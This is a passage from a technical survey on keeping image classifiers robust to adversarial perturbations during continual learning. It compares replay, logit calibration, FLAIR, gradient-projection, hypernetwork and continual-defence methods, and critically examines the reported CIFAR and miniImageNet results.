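If an unlabelled photograph resembles a cat, the old network will probably classify it as a cat, and the new network must do the same even when the image is perturbed. Using images that resemble the old classes should also largely avoid the conflict between distillation and learning new classes. A second term applies the TRADES penalty to the same images, which keeps the new network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions close to each other.

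The network has two classifiers on top of a shared feature extractor. The primary classifier trains on batches with equal numbers of images from each class and does better on old tasks. The auxiliary classifier trains on random batches, in which new images dominate, and does better on the latest task.

On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, distilling on clean unlabelled images gave 10.81% accuracy under PGD-20, worse than the 13.71% from a network trained adversarially on only 1,000 stored images. Attacking the unlabelled images during distillation raised accuracy to 21.67%, and adding the TRADES term raised it to 23.86%. Adding one further component raised it to 40.15%, close to the 40.39% from a network trained on all the data at once, which Chen and colleagues treat as the upper bound.

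At test time, that last component finds the 50 nearest neighbours of a test image among the stored and queried images and assigns it to a task by majority vote. The auxiliary classifier then handles images from the latest task, and the primary classifier handles the rest.

There are two reasons to doubt that this nearly closes the gap. First, the upper-bound network did not use a vote, and it scored only 21.35% on the last task, about half of the continual learner's 42.75%. Second, joint adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 50.93% under PGD-20 in Mi and colleagues' experiments, so 40.39% is a low upper bound.

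The other reason is that the attack, PGD, follows gradients, and a majority vote has no useful gradient. On the second task, the vote raised robust accuracy from 30.00% to 50.85%, although images assigned to old tasks still go to the primary classifier. Part of that gain may come from a weakened attack. Chen and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, whose random-search component could have tested this, so the 23.86% without the vote is the safer figure.

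Storing more images helped even when the number of queried images stayed the same. A version that distils features instead of outputs reached 17.30% with 10 stored images per class, 21.89% with 20 and 24.67% with 100. Searching by features worked better than picking unlabelled images at random, though random images still helped. On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, the best robust accuracy was 14.78%, compared with an upper bound of 21.68%.

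The unlabelled images came mainly from 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT withdrew in the summer of 2020, after Chen and colleagues had completed most of their experiments that spring. The Next Web (2020) reported that the dataset contained offensive images and used derogatory terms as categories, and that MIT urged researchers to delete their copies. Many researchers regard the dataset as coming from the same distribution as CIFAR-10, which made it unusually convenient. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with shrunken ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy in the version without adversarial training fell slightly, from 74.37% to 72.57%.

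### Blending old and new images near the boundary

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, introduces task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), which makes extra training images from the ones the learner already has. The method builds on an adversarially trained version of iCaRL, a replay method that also distils the old network's outputs. Its buffer holds 2,000 images, split equally among the classes seen so far, and favours images whose features lie near their class average.

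Typical images may be a poor choice for preserving robustness, because attacks succeed most easily on images near the boundary between classes. TABA finds such images at no extra cost. Adversarial training already attacks every image, so TABA marks the ones that the network misclassified under attack in the previous pass through the data. It then blends a marked image from the buffer, $(x_o,y_o)$, with a marked image from the new task, $(x_n,y_n)$:

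$$\bar{x}=\lambda x_o+(1-\lambda)x_n,\qquad \bar{y}=\lambda y_o+(1-\lambda)y_n,\qquad \lambda\in[0.45,\,0.55].$$

With $\lambda=0.48$, blending a stored cat image with a new truck image gives an image that is 48% cat and 52% truck, with a label in the same proportions. The network then trains on attacked versions of these blends together with the ordinary images. Mixup, an older technique, blends any two images in any proportion, while TABA keeps $\lambda$ in a narrow range so that each blend is close to halfway between an old class and a new one.

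The results below are for CIFAR-10 in five tasks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.36 | 36.83 | 16.71 |
| The same with Mixup | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 |
| The same with TABA | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

TABA's accuracy under AutoAttack was about half its accuracy under PGD. The PGD test used seven steps, the same as in training, and clearly missed many adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, TABA scored three points above its baseline and slightly below Mixup, but its clean accuracy was 19 points higher than Mixup's.

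The ablation only weakly supports the idea behind the method. Restricting Mixup to boundary images lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 20.36% to 15.45%. Pairing old images with new ones raised it only to 15.87%, and the narrow blending range brought it back up to 19.74%. On CIFAR-100, TABA improved AutoAttack accuracy from 9.99% to 11.21% when every task had the same number of classes, and from 9.71% to 11.43% when the number varied.

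Cho and colleagues later reimplemented TABA and got their best result with $\lambda$ near zero. Their version reached 24.18% under AutoAttack at $\lambda=0$, where a "blend" is just an image from the new task, and 18.45% at $\lambda=0.5$. Their adversarially trained iCaRL reached 25.87% without blending. They had no public code to work from and warn that their implementation may differ from the original. Even so, their results are a reason to retest boundary blending before relying on it to improve robustness.

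### Calibrating the scores of old classes

Mi and colleagues directly reduce the pressure that attacks on new images put on the logits of old classes. Their logit calibration adjusts each logit $z_j$ before calculating the loss:

$$\tilde{z}_j=z_j-v_j,\qquad v_j=-\log\frac{n_j}{\sum_k n_k}-\alpha_j.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of available training images of class $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is an extra constant. Subtracting the same amount from every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between classes matter. In terms of probabilities, the adjustment gives

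$$\tilde{p}_j=\frac{p_j\,n_j\,e^{\alpha_j}}{\sum_k p_k\,n_k\,e^{\alpha_k}}.$$

Suppose the buffer holds 100 cat images and the new task supplies 5,000 images for each of its two classes. An attacked truck image has a probability of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.60 for the two new classes together. Ignoring the extra constant, the calibrated probability of "cat" is

$$\tilde{p}_{\text{cat}}=\frac{0.40\times100}{0.40\times100+0.60\times5000}\approx0.013.$$

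The gradient pushing the cat logit down falls from 0.40 to 0.013, to about a thirtieth of its original size.

Calibration does the opposite for stored images. If an attacked cat image has a probability of 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for the new classes, calibration raises the new classes' share to about 0.97. Training then pushes the new classes' logits down more than twice as hard as it would without calibration, and pushes the cat logit up by the same total amount. A few stored images can therefore partly offset the much larger number of new ones.

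The network in these experiments has an output for every class from the start, including classes from future tasks. Calibrating only the old and current classes would leave the future ones badly out of balance, so Mi and colleagues give each future class the average of the adjustments made to the classes seen so far.

The second part of the method, robustness-aware replay, chooses the images to store. During training, a ten-step PGD attack tries to fool the network on each image. Let $k_x$ be the number of steps at which the network misclassifies image $x$. The buffer $\mathcal{M}$ is then a random sample of $m$ images that were hard to attack:

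$$\mathcal{M}\leftarrow\text{RandomSample}\big(\{x : k_x<5\},\,m\big).$$

This is the opposite of TABA, which favors fragile images. Mi and colleagues argue that images near the boundary make overfitting more likely when the buffer is small, while sturdier ones represent their class better. The selection adds almost no time because adversarial training runs the attack anyway. The full method takes 358 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 356 seconds for plain adversarial replay, according to the *Supplementary Materials*.

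The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in per cent before and after adding both parts to replay with a ResNet-18.

| Dataset and stored images | Adversarial training | Class-incremental, before | After | Task-incremental, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10, 200 | plain | 16.94 | 18.16 | 44.69 | 47.61 |
| Split-CIFAR10, 200 | TRADES | 15.53 | 18.35 | 51.50 | 59.59 |
| Split-CIFAR10, 5,120 | plain | 26.69 | 30.49 | 56.90 | 60.61 |
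| Split-CIFAR10, 5,120 | TRADES | 16.18 | 21.98 | 64.52 | 69.38 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 500 | plain | 5.54 | 6.68 | 19.56 | 20.26 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 500 | TRADES | 5.11 | 7.50 | 27.69 | 28.50 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 2,000 | plain | 7.01 | 9.16 | 24.04 | 25.59 |
| Split-CIFAR100, 2,000 | TRADES | 5.01 | 11.02 | 29.19 | 35.36 |

Gains in robust accuracy range from 1.14 to 6.01 points in the class-incremental setting and from 0.70 to 8.09 in the task-incremental setting. Mi and colleagues summarise the Split-CIFAR10 gains as 20.92 points in clean accuracy and 8.09 in robust accuracy, but the robust figure is task-incremental and the clean figure is class-incremental. The class-incremental networks whose clean accuracy rose from 22.42% to 43.34% improved by only 2.82 points under AutoAttack.

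In the class-incremental form, the method mainly restores clean accuracy, which fits its design of protecting old classes from being pushed down. Even with a tenth of the training data stored, the best accuracy under PGD is 30.49%, about 20 points below joint training.

Some of these results also vary a lot between random seeds. With TRADES and 5,120 images, the average of 21.98% has a standard deviation of 5.41 points, almost as large as the gain. Plain adversarial training with the same buffer was much steadier, averaging 30.49% with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. For plain adversarial training with 200 images, the main paper reports 35.68% clean accuracy after the improvements, but the *Supplementary Materials* report 47.70% for what appears to be the same configuration. The two PGD figures are close, at 18.40% and 18.20%.

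When Mi and colleagues added the parts one at a time to TRADES with 200 images, calibration produced most of the gain in class-incremental PGD accuracy, raising it from 15.72% to 18.58%. Adding replay selection raised it further to 19.81%, but this increase was smaller than the variation between seeds. Replay selection alone slightly lowered class-incremental accuracy, to 15.50%, but raised task-incremental accuracy from 51.33% to 59.50%. Choosing sturdy images seems to help the network separate classes within a task much more than it helps separate old classes from new ones.

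A vision transformer with 200 stored images improved the most, with class-incremental AutoAttack accuracy rising from 17.71% to 30.24%. No ResNet-18 result with a buffer this small comes close. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes in ten tasks, the gain was negligible with 200 stored images (1.92% to 2.05%) and small with 5,120 (2.21% to 2.79%).

Mi and colleagues also ran an "adaptive" attack, which calculated its perturbations through the calibrated logits. An adaptive attack should be at least as strong as a generic one, but this one was much weaker. With TRADES and 200 images, accuracy was 41.76% under the modified AutoAttack and 18.35% under the ordinary version, so the test provides no extra evidence of robustness. The results from RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, are more reassuring. The defence success rate against RayS was 17.49%, close to the accuracy under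 ordinary AutoAttack. Without the improvements, the same learner had shown a suspicious gap between the two.

### Preserving how the old network responds to an attack

Cho and colleagues designed FLAIR (flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness) to work with or without stored images. It always keeps the previous network, $f_{t-1}$, while training the new one. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x+\delta$, the loss is

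$$\ell\big([f_t(x+\delta)]_{\text{new}},\,y\big)+a\,\ell\big([f_t(x+\delta)]_{\text{old}},\,f_{t-1}(x+\delta)\big)+b\,D\big(\Delta_t,\,\Delta_{t-1}\big).$$

The first term trains the model on the new classes. It applies binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, only to the outputs for new classes. With the logits separated this way, an attacked truck image cannot lower the cat output through this term. Mi and colleagues' calibration greatly reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

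The second term keeps the outputs for old classes close to those of the old network on the same attacked image. The first term no longer acts on those outputs, so the two terms do not conflict.

The third term addresses the loss of flatness around old inputs. It uses the change that the attack causes in a network's output. By the same Taylor expansion that describes flatness, this change depends on slope and curvature:

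$$\Delta_t=f_t(x+\delta)-f_t(x)\approx\nabla f_t(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_t(x)\,\delta.$$

If $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_{t-1}$ match, the two networks have nearly the same combined slope and curvature in the direction of the attack. Suppose an attack raised the old network's cat output from 0.30 to 0.35. A new network whose cat output goes from 0.10 to 0.15 fully satisfies the third term because its output also rises by 0.05, but one whose output goes from 0.10 to 0.50 does not.

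Matching the Hessians directly would take far more computation. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so the Hessian of a single output has more than nine million entries. Computing the output difference requires only predictions on the clean and attacked images. But matching it constrains the network only along the attack direction, and only at the images available for training, which all belong to the new task if there is no buffer.

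The constraint seems to carry over to old images. On Split-CIFAR10 without a buffer, adding the third term reduced gradient forgetting on old test images from 0.964 to 0.582 and Hessian forgetting from 1.139 to 0.665.

FLAIR+ adds stronger data augmentation to make up for the small amount of data in each task. It uses two standard sets of image changes, RandAugment and AutoAugment.

### Results with 2,000 stored images

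The table compares FLAIR with some of the baselines, all trained by Cho and colleagues with a ResNet-18. Baselines marked "Augmented" received the same kind of augmentation as FLAIR+. R-LUCIR is an adversarially trained replay method that distils the old network's features.

| Method | Clean, Split-CIFAR10 (%) | AutoAttack, Split-CIFAR10 (%) | R-BWT, Split-CIFAR10 | AutoAttack, Split-CIFAR100 (%) | AutoAttack, Split-SVHN (%) |
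|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73 | 23.86 | −59.35 | 7.20 | 18.62 |
| Plain, augmented | 56.83 | 27.54 | −54.50 | 8.74 | 25.30 |
| iCaRL, augmented | 55.44 | 26.55 | −10.09 | 13.61 | 32.12 |
| R-LUCIR, augmented | 61.54 | 29.81 | −56.48 | 10.66 | 26.08 |
| FLAIR | 63.81 | 27.65 | −12.08 | 13.45 | 29.77 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29 | 30.06 | −12.49 | 14.43 | 40.10 |

On Split-CIFAR10, FLAIR+ reached 30.06% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.86% for plain adversarial training. Adding augmentation alone raised plain adversarial training to 27.54%, more than half of that difference. R-LUCIR with augmentation came within 0.25 points of FLAIR+. That gap could easily be due to chance, since FLAIR+ varied by 0.42 points across four repeated runs without a buffer.

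FLAIR+'s advantage over augmented baselines was also small on Split-CIFAR100, where it beat iCaRL by 0.82 points. The advantage was much larger on Split-SVHN, the house-number sequence, where it beat TABA, the closest augmented baseline, by about seven points.

With another architecture, MobileNetV2, R-LUCIR was more robust than FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR10. It reached 29.00% under AutoAttack even without augmentation, compared with 28.07% for FLAIR+. FLAIR+ still led on the other two datasets.

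A smaller buffer reduced the gain on Split-CIFAR10. With 500 stored images, FLAIR+ scored 24.74% under AutoAttack, compared with 19.30% for plain adversarial training and 23.26% for unaugmented iCaRL. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet with 2,000 stored images, FLAIR+ scored 7.78%, compared with 2.25% for plain adversarial training, but this is still very low.

### Without a buffer, FLAIR forgets less partly because it learns less

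FLAIR's effect on forgetting is large even when it stores no images.

| Method | Clean, Split-CIFAR10 (%) | AutoAttack, Split-CIFAR10 (%) | R-BWT, Split-CIFAR10 | AutoAttack, Split-CIFAR100 (%) | AutoAttack, Split-SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 18.98 | 16.27 | −72.36 | 4.73 | 6.45 |
| FLAIR | 43.64 | 17.02 | −22.09 | 8.59 | 15.96 |
| FLAIR+ | 44.22 | 20.46 | −24.66 | 10.20 | 27.21 |

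On Split-CIFAR10, FLAIR reduced the average loss of robust accuracy on earlier tasks from 72 to 22 percentage points, but average accuracy under AutoAttack rose by less than one point.

Just after learning each of the four earlier tasks, FLAIR's PGD accuracy averaged at most about 45%, compared with about 72% for plain adversarial training, which then lost nearly all of it. The 45% limit follows from FLAIR's final PGD accuracy, which averaged 18.42% over five tasks (about 92 points in total), and its average loss of 22.09 points on each earlier task (about 88 in total). Even if all 92 remaining points belonged to the earlier tasks, that gives only about 180 points to divide among four tasks. Any robust accuracy on the last task would lower the limit further.

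FLAIR therefore had less robustness to lose, so its low R-BWT does not mean that it kept most of the robustness that plain adversarial training lost. Its total robustness is similar to that of plain adversarial training, but it is spread over several tasks instead of being almost entirely on the last one. This is an improvement for anyone who needs the model to recognise old classes, and it explains the much higher clean accuracy.

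The separated logits probably explain why FLAIR starts lower. When the network trains on an attacked truck image, the first term does not lower the cat output, and the second term holds that output near the old network's value. An attacker can then fool the network by raising "cat" above "truck", because FLAIR never explicitly trains the boundary between them. Plain adversarial training defends against this by pushing the cat output down, but that makes the network forget cats. Without images of old classes, it is hard to learn a robust boundary between cats and trucks while still remembering cats.

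The ablation fits this account. Using separated logits and distillation without the flatness term or augmentation raised clean accuracy to 40.24% and improved R-BWT to −28.41, but AutoAttack accuracy was 15.84%, slightly below that of plain adversarial training. Adding the flatness term raised AutoAttack accuracy to 17.02%, and then adding augmentation raised it to 20.46%. FLAIR improved the average much more on the other two datasets, with the largest gain on Split-SVHN.

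### Figures from different papers cannot be ranked

Mi and colleagues reached 30.49% on Split-CIFAR10, and FLAIR+ reached 30.06% with fewer than half as many stored images. Their training settings differ too much to conclude that FLAIR+ does equally well with less storage. The baselines already differ, at 26.69% and 23.86%, and only FLAIR+ used the stronger augmentation. RCIL-QUD cannot be ranked with them either, since it used thousands of extra unlabelled images and was tested only against PGD.

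The same baseline can score very differently in different papers. Bai and colleagues reported 16.71% accuracy under AutoAttack for adversarially trained iCaRL with 2,000 stored images, while Cho and colleagues reported 25.87% with the same network architecture, dataset and buffer size. This nine-point gap exceeds the class-incremental AutoAttack gain from any of these methods on Split-CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18. DER++, a replay method that also stores the network's old outputs, reached 45.43% clean accuracy with 200 stored images in Mi and colleagues' adversarial experiments, but only 27.75% with 2,000 images in Cho and colleagues' experiments.

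Tuning may account for some of this. Cho and colleagues searched over loss weights for their own method and every baseline, and reported the best results. Mi and colleagues mostly kept the original papers' settings, which were chosen for other conditions. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons across papers, although reimplementing a competing method, as Cho and colleagues did with TABA, can still put it at a disadvantage.

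All these scores come from attacks on the final network, but an attacker might instead prepare examples on an earlier version. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) examines this threat for several defences on Split-CIFAR100.

### Replay in other kinds of sequence

Two methods from 2026 apply replay to a different problem, in which the attacks change over time. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on a sequence of attack types with only a few examples of each. Their method models features from earlier attacks as a mixture of Gaussians, then generates artificial features from it to replay during later training. A balanced loss keeps the latest attack from dominating the updates. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Replaying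 generated features avoids relying on a handful of stored images, but it doesn't address the competition between old and new classes that calibration and separated logits target.

*CLaaS* (2026) combines a replay buffer with self-distillation to train a defending model online on a stream of adversarial scenarios. It measures how often the model's responses pass a verifier, so the scores have no perturbation budget and are not comparable with the image results. Over nine trials, self-distillation achieved more than three times the final performance of placing past examples in the model's context, with half the forgetting. Keeping examples in the buffer for longer improved generalisation up to a point, after which training collapsed.

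## Keeping robustness without stored data

A continual learner may have to work without any of its earlier data. Privacy rules can require a hospital to delete its patients' scans after training, and people who download a trained model rarely receive its training data. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) gives privacy protection and legal restrictions as reasons a defender may lack the data used to defend against earlier attacks. Public datasets can also be withdrawn, as 80 Million Tiny Images was.

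FLAIR can work without old images by applying a copy of the old network to new images. Another approach restricts the weight updates so that learning a new task barely changes how the network processes old images.

### Gradient projection memory

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the images from an old task produce inputs in only a few directions, the weights can change in all other directions without affecting how the layer handles those images. Gradient projection memory (GPM), which Saha, Garg and Roy introduced in 2021, finds the directions the old task uses and blocks weight changes along them.

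After each task, GPM runs a small sample of images through the network and collects the inputs to layer $l$ as the rows of a matrix $X^l$. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into

$$X^l=U\Lambda V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the inputs' total squared size they account for. GPM keeps just enough of them to reach a chosen share, such as 97%, and adds them as columns to a matrix $P^l$. It can then discard the images. When a later task produces a gradient $g$ for the weights of one neuron, GPM removes the part of $g$ that lies along the stored directions:

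$$g\leftarrow g-P^l(P^l)^{\top}g.$$

The resulting weight change $\Delta W^l$ satisfies $X^l\Delta W^l\approx 0$, so the layer's output for old images stays almost the same. If this holds at every layer, the whole network's output for those images also stays almost the same.

### Protecting the response to perturbations

GPM protects the network's outputs on clean images, but an attacked image can push a layer's input in a direction that GPM has not stored. For example, suppose clean images from an old task give a neuron with weights $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ inputs along $(1,0,0)$, such as $(2,0,0)$. A small perturbation of the image can move that input along $(0,1,0)$, to $(2,\,0.1,\,0)$.

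Suppose a new task produces the gradient $(3,4,5)$. GPM removes the component along $(1,0,0)$ and leaves $(0,4,5)$. The neuron's output on the clean image is $2w_1$, which cannot change. Its output on the perturbed image is $2w_1+0.1w_2$, and $w_2$ can change. After enough updates, the neuron could respond strongly to a perturbation that used to have no effect on it.

Ru, Cao and colleagues address this in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* with Double Gradient Projection (DGP). It also stores the directions in which a layer's input moves when the image changes, here $(0,1,0)$. Removing both components leaves $(0,0,5)$, so the neuron's outputs on the clean and perturbed images both stay the same. In general, DGP adds the constraint

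$$\frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l=0,$$

where $\partial X^l/\partial X$ contains the gradients of the layer's inputs with respect to the original images.

DGP preserves the network's sensitivity to perturbations, whether low or high, so it needs a defence that first makes that sensitivity low. In their main experiments, Ru and colleagues used input gradient regularisation, which adds to the training loss a penalty, $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|$, on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image.

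The extra protection reduces plasticity, the room left to learn. In the example, the squared length of the gradient falls from 50 to 41 with GPM and to 25 with DGP. If the new task's gradient were $(3,4,0)$, DGP would remove all of it and the neuron would learn nothing. Real layers have many more dimensions, but every task adds stored directions. When these fill the available space, DGP can compress them with another decomposition, which weakens the protection somewhat. DGP also takes twice the memory and computing time of GPM.

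Applying the new constraint exactly would take a lot of computation, because each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image has its own effect on every layer. Ru and colleagues therefore add up these effects before applying it. The sum describes how a layer's input would change if every colour value rose by the same small amount, whereas an attacker raises some values and lowers others. Suppose an output has slopes of 1 and 1 for two colour values, and later training changes them to 5 and −3. The sum is still 2, but an attack that shifts each value by $\epsilon$ can now change the output by $8\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$. Constraining the sum therefore gives only a weak guarantee. In practice, gradients on images from the first task changed fairly slowly as DGP learned later tasks.

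### What the projections preserve

Ru and colleagues trained an AlexNet, an older and simpler design than ResNet, on the ten tasks of Split-CIFAR100. They used a variant of ResNet-18 for Split-miniImageNet, which has ten tasks of five classes from a subset of ImageNet. They only plotted the Split-miniImageNet results, but *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) lists the numbers.

All the methods below used input gradient regularisation. GEM, the only one in the table with a replay buffer, stores 200 examples per task.

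| Method | Split-CIFAR100, AutoAttack (%) | Split-CIFAR100, PGD (%) | Split-miniImageNet, AutoAttack (%) | Split-miniImageNet, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 10.3 | 12.8 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| EWC, weight penalty | 12.6 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| SI, weight penalty | 13.0 | 15.2 | 20.4 | 21.3 |
| GEM | 21.2 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 23.8 |
| GPM | 34.4 | 36.6 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| DGP | 36.6 | 39.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |

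The model is given each image's task, so guessing would score 10% on Split-CIFAR100 and 20% on Split-miniImageNet. Ordinary training ended at about those levels.

On Split-CIFAR100, GPM's original projection raised AutoAttack accuracy by 24 points, and DGP's extra directions added only another 2.2. On Split-miniImageNet, each added about six points. On two easier sequences made from handwritten digits, the extra directions raised AutoAttack accuracy from about 70% to 81.6%.

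DGP reduced plasticity only modestly on Split-CIFAR100. Based on final accuracy and backward transfer, AutoAttack accuracy on a newly learned task averaged about 51% with ordinary training and 47% with DGP, but DGP retained far more of that accuracy as the model learned later tasks.

DGP's clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 is uncertain. The original table lists 67.2% under FGSM and 48.0% on unaltered images, but an attack should not raise accuracy by 19 points. Krukowski and colleagues swap the two columns. However, Ru and colleagues write that DGP had slightly lower clean accuracy than GPM, which is true only with the columns in their original order.

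Three features of the set-up make these results easier to achieve than the class-incremental ones. The model receives the task identity at test time. Each task also has its own first layer and, on these two datasets, its own final classifier, and later tasks can't overwrite them. Ru and colleagues tried freezing a shared first layer instead, but this seriously reduced the network's ability to learn. The perturbations are also small. AutoAttack's budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and PGD's was 4/255.

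### Weight penalties combined with a defence

EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from its old value $\theta_i^*$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

The factor $F_i$ estimates how much the weight matters for earlier tasks. Combined with input gradient regularisation, EWC scored only 2.3 points higher than ordinary training under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR100 and 0.8 points higher on Split-miniImageNet. SI, which estimates importance differently, did no better overall.

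The three-input neuron suggests one reason. EWC normally estimates each weight's importance from clean images, where $w_2$ has no effect because its input is zero. So EWC would treat $w_2$ as unimportant and let it change, even though $w_2$ controls the response to the perturbation.

Ru and colleagues suspect a broader conflict, in which the defence also stops continual-learning methods from preserving clean accuracy. They did not report EWC without the defence in the same set-up, so the weak results for EWC with the defence could partly reflect EWC itself. The conflict is also not universal. On Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits differently, EWC reached 39.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 14.1% for ordinary training.

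Their better evidence comes from changing the defence. GPM's clean accuracy on Permuted MNIST fell faster with distillation than with input gradient regularisation, and ended up close to that of ordinary training with distillation. Since the continual-learning method stayed the same, the choice of defence evidently affected how well it worked.

PGD could greatly overstate robustness in these experiments. On Permuted MNIST, GEM kept 75.5% accuracy under PGD but only 12.1% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack had half the perturbation budget.

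### Generating separate weights for each task

SHIELD, the method of Krukowski and colleagues, avoids DGP's growing store of directions. It uses a hypernetwork, a network $\mathcal{H}$ that generates the weights of another network. Each task $s$ has a short trainable vector $e_s$, and the hypernetwork turns this into a full set of classifier weights. While learning task $t$, SHIELD adds a penalty proportional to

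$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s<t}\big\|\mathcal{H}(e_s;\Phi^*)-\mathcal{H}(e_s;\Phi)\big\|^2,$$

where $\Phi^*$ and $\Phi$ are the hypernetwork's old and new weights. This keeps the classifiers for earlier tasks nearly unchanged, including how they respond to perturbed images, and needs no old data.

The robustness comes from interval bound propagation. Instead of a single image, the classifier processes a box containing every image within $\epsilon$ of it. A layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns a box with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ into one with

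$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r.$$

This gives a lower and an upper bound on every logit. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all other classes, no perturbation in the box can change the decision. This certificate of robustness does not depend on the strength of any test attack.

SHIELD reached 60.91% accuracy under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR100 and 56.22% on Split-miniImageNet, compared with 36.6% and 32.1% for DGP. The supplement to *SHIELD* (2026) reports that a smaller version, with about as many trainable parameters as DGP's network, reached 54.55% on Split-CIFAR100. The DGP figures come from the original DGP paper, where the models were trained with a different defence, so the comparison does not show how much the hypernetwork contributed. SHIELD's main results also rely on the task identity, although Krukowski and colleagues report an extension to the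 class-incremental setting.

SHIELD scored 45.37% under FGSM but 59.77% under PGD on Split-CIFAR100, a result that needs an explanation. The listed settings appear to give both attacks a budget of 4/255. If so, PGD, the multi-step attack, should have done at least as much damage as FGSM.

The paper's guarantee against forgetting is also weaker than it looks, because its condition covers only the clean image. According to the theorem, an old image keeps its certificate if none of its logits changes by more than half the certified margin. Suppose an input is $x=0$, the perturbation budget is 1, the correct logit is always 1 and a rival logit is $wx$. With $w=0$, the margin is 1. Raising $w$ to 5 changes neither logit at $x=0$, but at $x=1$ the rival logit is 5 and the input is misclassified. A sound condition would have to limit how much the logit bounds change over the whole box of allowed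 inputs.

*Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also adds a component for each task, a small expert that draws on a shared backbone and on features from earlier experts.

### When new attacks arrive instead of new classes

A deployed model may keep the same classes but face new kinds of attack. Training it against the latest attack can erase its robustness to an earlier one. Zhou and Hua use the term "continual adversarial defence" for the task of preventing this loss.

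When new classes arrive in sequence, the learner must separate them from old classes whose images it no longer has. When new attacks arrive instead, the current data still covers every class and the attacks don't change the correct labels, so the learner lacks only the perturbations made by earlier attacks. A defender who still has the training images and the old attack program can regenerate those perturbations. The no-data restriction therefore matters mainly when the images or the program are missing, or when repeating every attack takes too much computation.

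Zhou and Hua's method, anisotropic and isotropic replay (AIR), uses pseudo-replay, in which altered versions of the current images stand in for old data. It keeps the previous network $f_{t-1}$ and trains the new one, $f_t$, in four parts:

1. Ordinary adversarial training teaches $f_t$ to classify a batch $X_t$ of images perturbed by the new attack.
2. AIR adds random noise to these images and rotates, crops, flips or partly erases them. The new network must match the old network's outputs on the results. The changes partly break up the new attack's pattern, leaving images in the same general neighbourhood as those the old attack produced.
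3. AIR blends pairs of images from the batch, giving each between 30% and 70% of the weight, and the new network must again match the old one. The old network processes the blend itself, because averaging its outputs for the two separate images sometimes made training collapse.
4. A further penalty encourages the new network to give similar outputs for an attacked image and its noisy version.

The matching loss in parts 2 and 3 is

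$$\text{KL}\big(f_t(X'),\,f_{t-1}(X')\big),$$

where $X'$ is the altered batch and KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities.

The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34-10 trained on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples in two orders. "Fixed features" reuses the features learned at the first stage.

| Training order | Test images | Plain sequential training | EWC | Fixed features | AIR | All three together |
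|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, FGSM, PGD | Clean | 70.93 | 68.31 | 37.95 | 75.75 | 70.62 |
| Clean, FGSM, PGD | FGSM | 40.70 | 45.09 | 53.28 | 53.51 | 51.35 |
| Clean, FGSM, PGD | PGD | 44.04 | 36.57 | 40.62 | 43.12 | 44.36 |
| PGD, FGSM, clean | PGD | 21.87 | 27.32 | 44.42 | 42.35 | 44.36 |
| PGD, FGSM, clean | FGSM | 36.80 | 51.66 | 53.63 | 52.44 | 51.35 |
| PGD, FGSM, clean | Clean | 84.59 | 75.22 | 73.77 | 76.66 | 70.62 |

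Forgetting was worst when training moved from the hard attack to easier data. Plain training ended with 21.87% accuracy under PGD, while AIR kept 42.35%, close to the 44.36% from training on everything together. On CIFAR-10, class-incremental methods without stored images have fallen far short of their joint-training results, which is consistent with the view that learning a sequence of new attacks is easier than learning a sequence of new classes.

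In this order, however, fixed features did slightly better than AIR on both attacks and lost only three points of clean accuracy. A network that has already learned robust features can keep them by not changing them. AIR has a clearer advantage when the first stage uses clean images, because the features learned there are not robust enough to reuse.

The choice of attacks also limits what the experiment can show. FGSM and PGD had the same budget of 8/255, so every image that FGSM can produce is also available to PGD, and a defender with a PGD-trained model would have little reason to retrain it on FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM alone can leave a network vulnerable to PGD even without a change of task, so some of the measured forgetting may come from this weakness. Zhou and Hua did not test against AutoAttack, and they note that AIR's performance can fluctuate during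 training.

### Sequences of more varied attacks

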